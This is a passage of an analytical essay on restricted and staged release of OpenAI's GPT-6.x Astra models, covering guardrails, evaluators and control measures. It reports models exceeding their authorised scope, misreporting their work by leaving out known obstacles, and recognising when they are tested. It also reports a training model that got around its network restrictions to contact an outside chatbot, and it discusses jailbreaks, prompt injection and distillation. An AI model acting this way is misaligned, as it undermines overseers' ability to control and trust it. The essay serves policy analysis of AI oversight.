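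This restriction is weaker than leaving a mailbox unconnected. No prompt can make an assistant read a mailbox it has no access to, but the public version of Astra still has its hacking skills, and a jailbreak may get around the guardrails that withhold them. The UK AI Security Institute had found such jailbreaks for OpenAI's two previous models, some within hours.

Tighter guardrails also hinder honest security work. According to Infobae, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions for GPT-6.2 and admitted that they limit some legitimate research. Astra 6.2 is better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor but less useful for permitted security tasks. As a partial answer, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, a separate version of Astra that vetted professionals can use for authorised research on vulnerabilities. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it to attack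 only the targets a researcher is allowed to test.

### The withheld model

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

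An agent that exceeds its instructions is malfunctioning even if nobody has attacked it. Vetting users would not have solved this, because an honest user could trigger the fault with an ordinary request. OpenAI might have released the model without access to files, accounts and outside services, but it would then have been much less useful as an agent.

The academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that a developer can train a model to pass the tests it failed without removing the underlying problem.

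The next release gives some reason to take that warning seriously. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the successor, on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Problems with accurate reporting were one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The comparison is with the older GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than the withheld model. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes good test results less reassuring.

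### OpenAI's checks before each stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sorts dangerous abilities into levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also do so during development. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains in more detail how the company applies such checks. A model goes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews it and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, describes the main defences at each stage.

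During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Before employees use the model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work, much like OpenAI's deployment simulations. At this stage the model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Staff are easier to supervise than the public, but they give the model access to unusually valuable data. The model also reads text from the internet, so prompt injection is a danger even before any customer has the model.

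Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews warnings raised while its staff were using the model. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. After the release, OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, and it reserves some advanced abilities for vetted cybersecurity and life science users.

An incident on 20 September, shortly before OpenAI published this account, shows how the research safeguards worked in practice. A model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The shutdown switch takes 35 seconds, but someone must first decide to use it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and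 added two independent barriers.

OpenAI still judges its own evidence. A group of its managers recommends whether a model is safe enough to release, its leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing the most advanced training runs. The company wants the documentation to resemble the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that standard aspirational.

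### The outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with access like that of employees. Two months later the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
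- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seemed free to speak to employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule may well deter employees from reporting that managers ignored a warning.

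The newsletter thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. It also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but several of the article's criticisms match how the evaluators themselves describe their terms.

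OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators may ask to speak to more employees. Apollo's terms also contain real protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

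Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is normal practice for software flaws and protects users during the repair. It is less suitable for a judgement about whether to release a model, because the public may not see that judgement until after the launch.

The assessments' biggest limitation for the dispute over early release is that they don't cover jailbreaks by users or instructions planted by strangers. They cover only models that misbehave on their own and OpenAI's ability to detect this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to examine how test results affect release decisions, but not until a follow-up in early 2027.

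### Objections to restricted release

Restricted release lets a company decide whom to protect. A large software firm may get months to test its products with a powerful model while a hospital or a small business gets nothing. Defenders reply that repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them. That is true of browsers and operating systems, but such repairs don't help a hospital whose weaknesses are in its own old or badly configured machines. OpenAI acknowledges that underfunded maintenance and weak access controls leave many organisations exposed, and early access for a few partners cannot fix either problem. If a government or an independent body chose the recipients, the company would no longer decide whom to protect, but there would still be too few people to do the repairs.

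Critics also say outsiders cannot check a system they are not allowed to use. The case of GPT-2 suggests they can check some of it, since Cornell's researchers studied unreleased versions and anyone could examine the published samples. But OpenAI chose the partners and the samples. Independent researchers would have more reason to trust a restriction if they could apply for access under published rules and report unwelcome results.

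A model released under restricted access can leak, as LLaMA did. A company can avoid handing out the model's files by keeping it on its own computers, but customers can still train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that such a copy may learn hacking skills without the original's safeguards, possibly even from harmless programming answers. Records of the model's private reasoning are especially useful for distillation. OpenAI's own automated attacks succeeded in extracting that reasoning 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. The result is more convincing because the attacks adapted to the defence, but it does not cover copying from ordinary answers. Releasing a collection of samples like GPT-2's would now carry a similar risk, since text that helps people build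 a detector may also help someone train a rival model.

A rival may release a comparable system while a careful company waits. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking ability, so a restriction may be useful for less time than its developer hopes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that any such change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and will still leave its safeguards more protective. This limits a race to the bottom but doesn't rule one out, because small changes by several companies can add up to a substantial risk.

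People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants a common standard requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of ability, so that careful companies aren't put at a disadvantage. Such a standard would answer the objection if it bound everyone, including developers of open-weight models in other countries. Until then, a company that delays a release is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

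Finally, withholding a model can be good publicity, because calling it too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful. The attention can also be counterproductive. Solaiman and colleagues believed that news coverage of their GPT-2 announcement had prompted the online talk about misuse. But publicity does not show that a restriction is insincere, and some decisions involve embarrassing admissions. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and reported its work badly. A better test of sincerity is whether the company publishes the results that led to its decision and the conditions for lifting the restriction.

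### Matching the restriction to the danger

If the main danger is misuse by customers, a developer should vet them and monitor their use. Vetting and monitoring are most worthwhile when offenders cannot get similar help elsewhere and defenders can use the extra time to fix vulnerabilities. If the danger comes from text by strangers that the assistant reads, the developer should limit what the assistant can access.

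A developer that does not know which faults to expect has a good reason to release the system to a small group first, provided the likely failures are noticeable and reversible. If somebody has already found a serious fault and engineers know how to repair it, as with Recall, the developer should repair it before launch. Withholding the whole model makes sense when the model may cause serious harm in response to ordinary requests and removing a few functions would not contain that harm.

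Open-weight models need the most caution at each stage of release because the developer cannot withdraw a version once it is out. Releasing smaller versions first helps only if they are clearly less dangerous than the larger ones and the developer waits long enough between releases to see what people do with them.

The release of a comparable system by a rival weakens the case for restrictions meant to prevent misuse, but it doesn't weaken the case for restrictions that protect a product's users from planted instructions.
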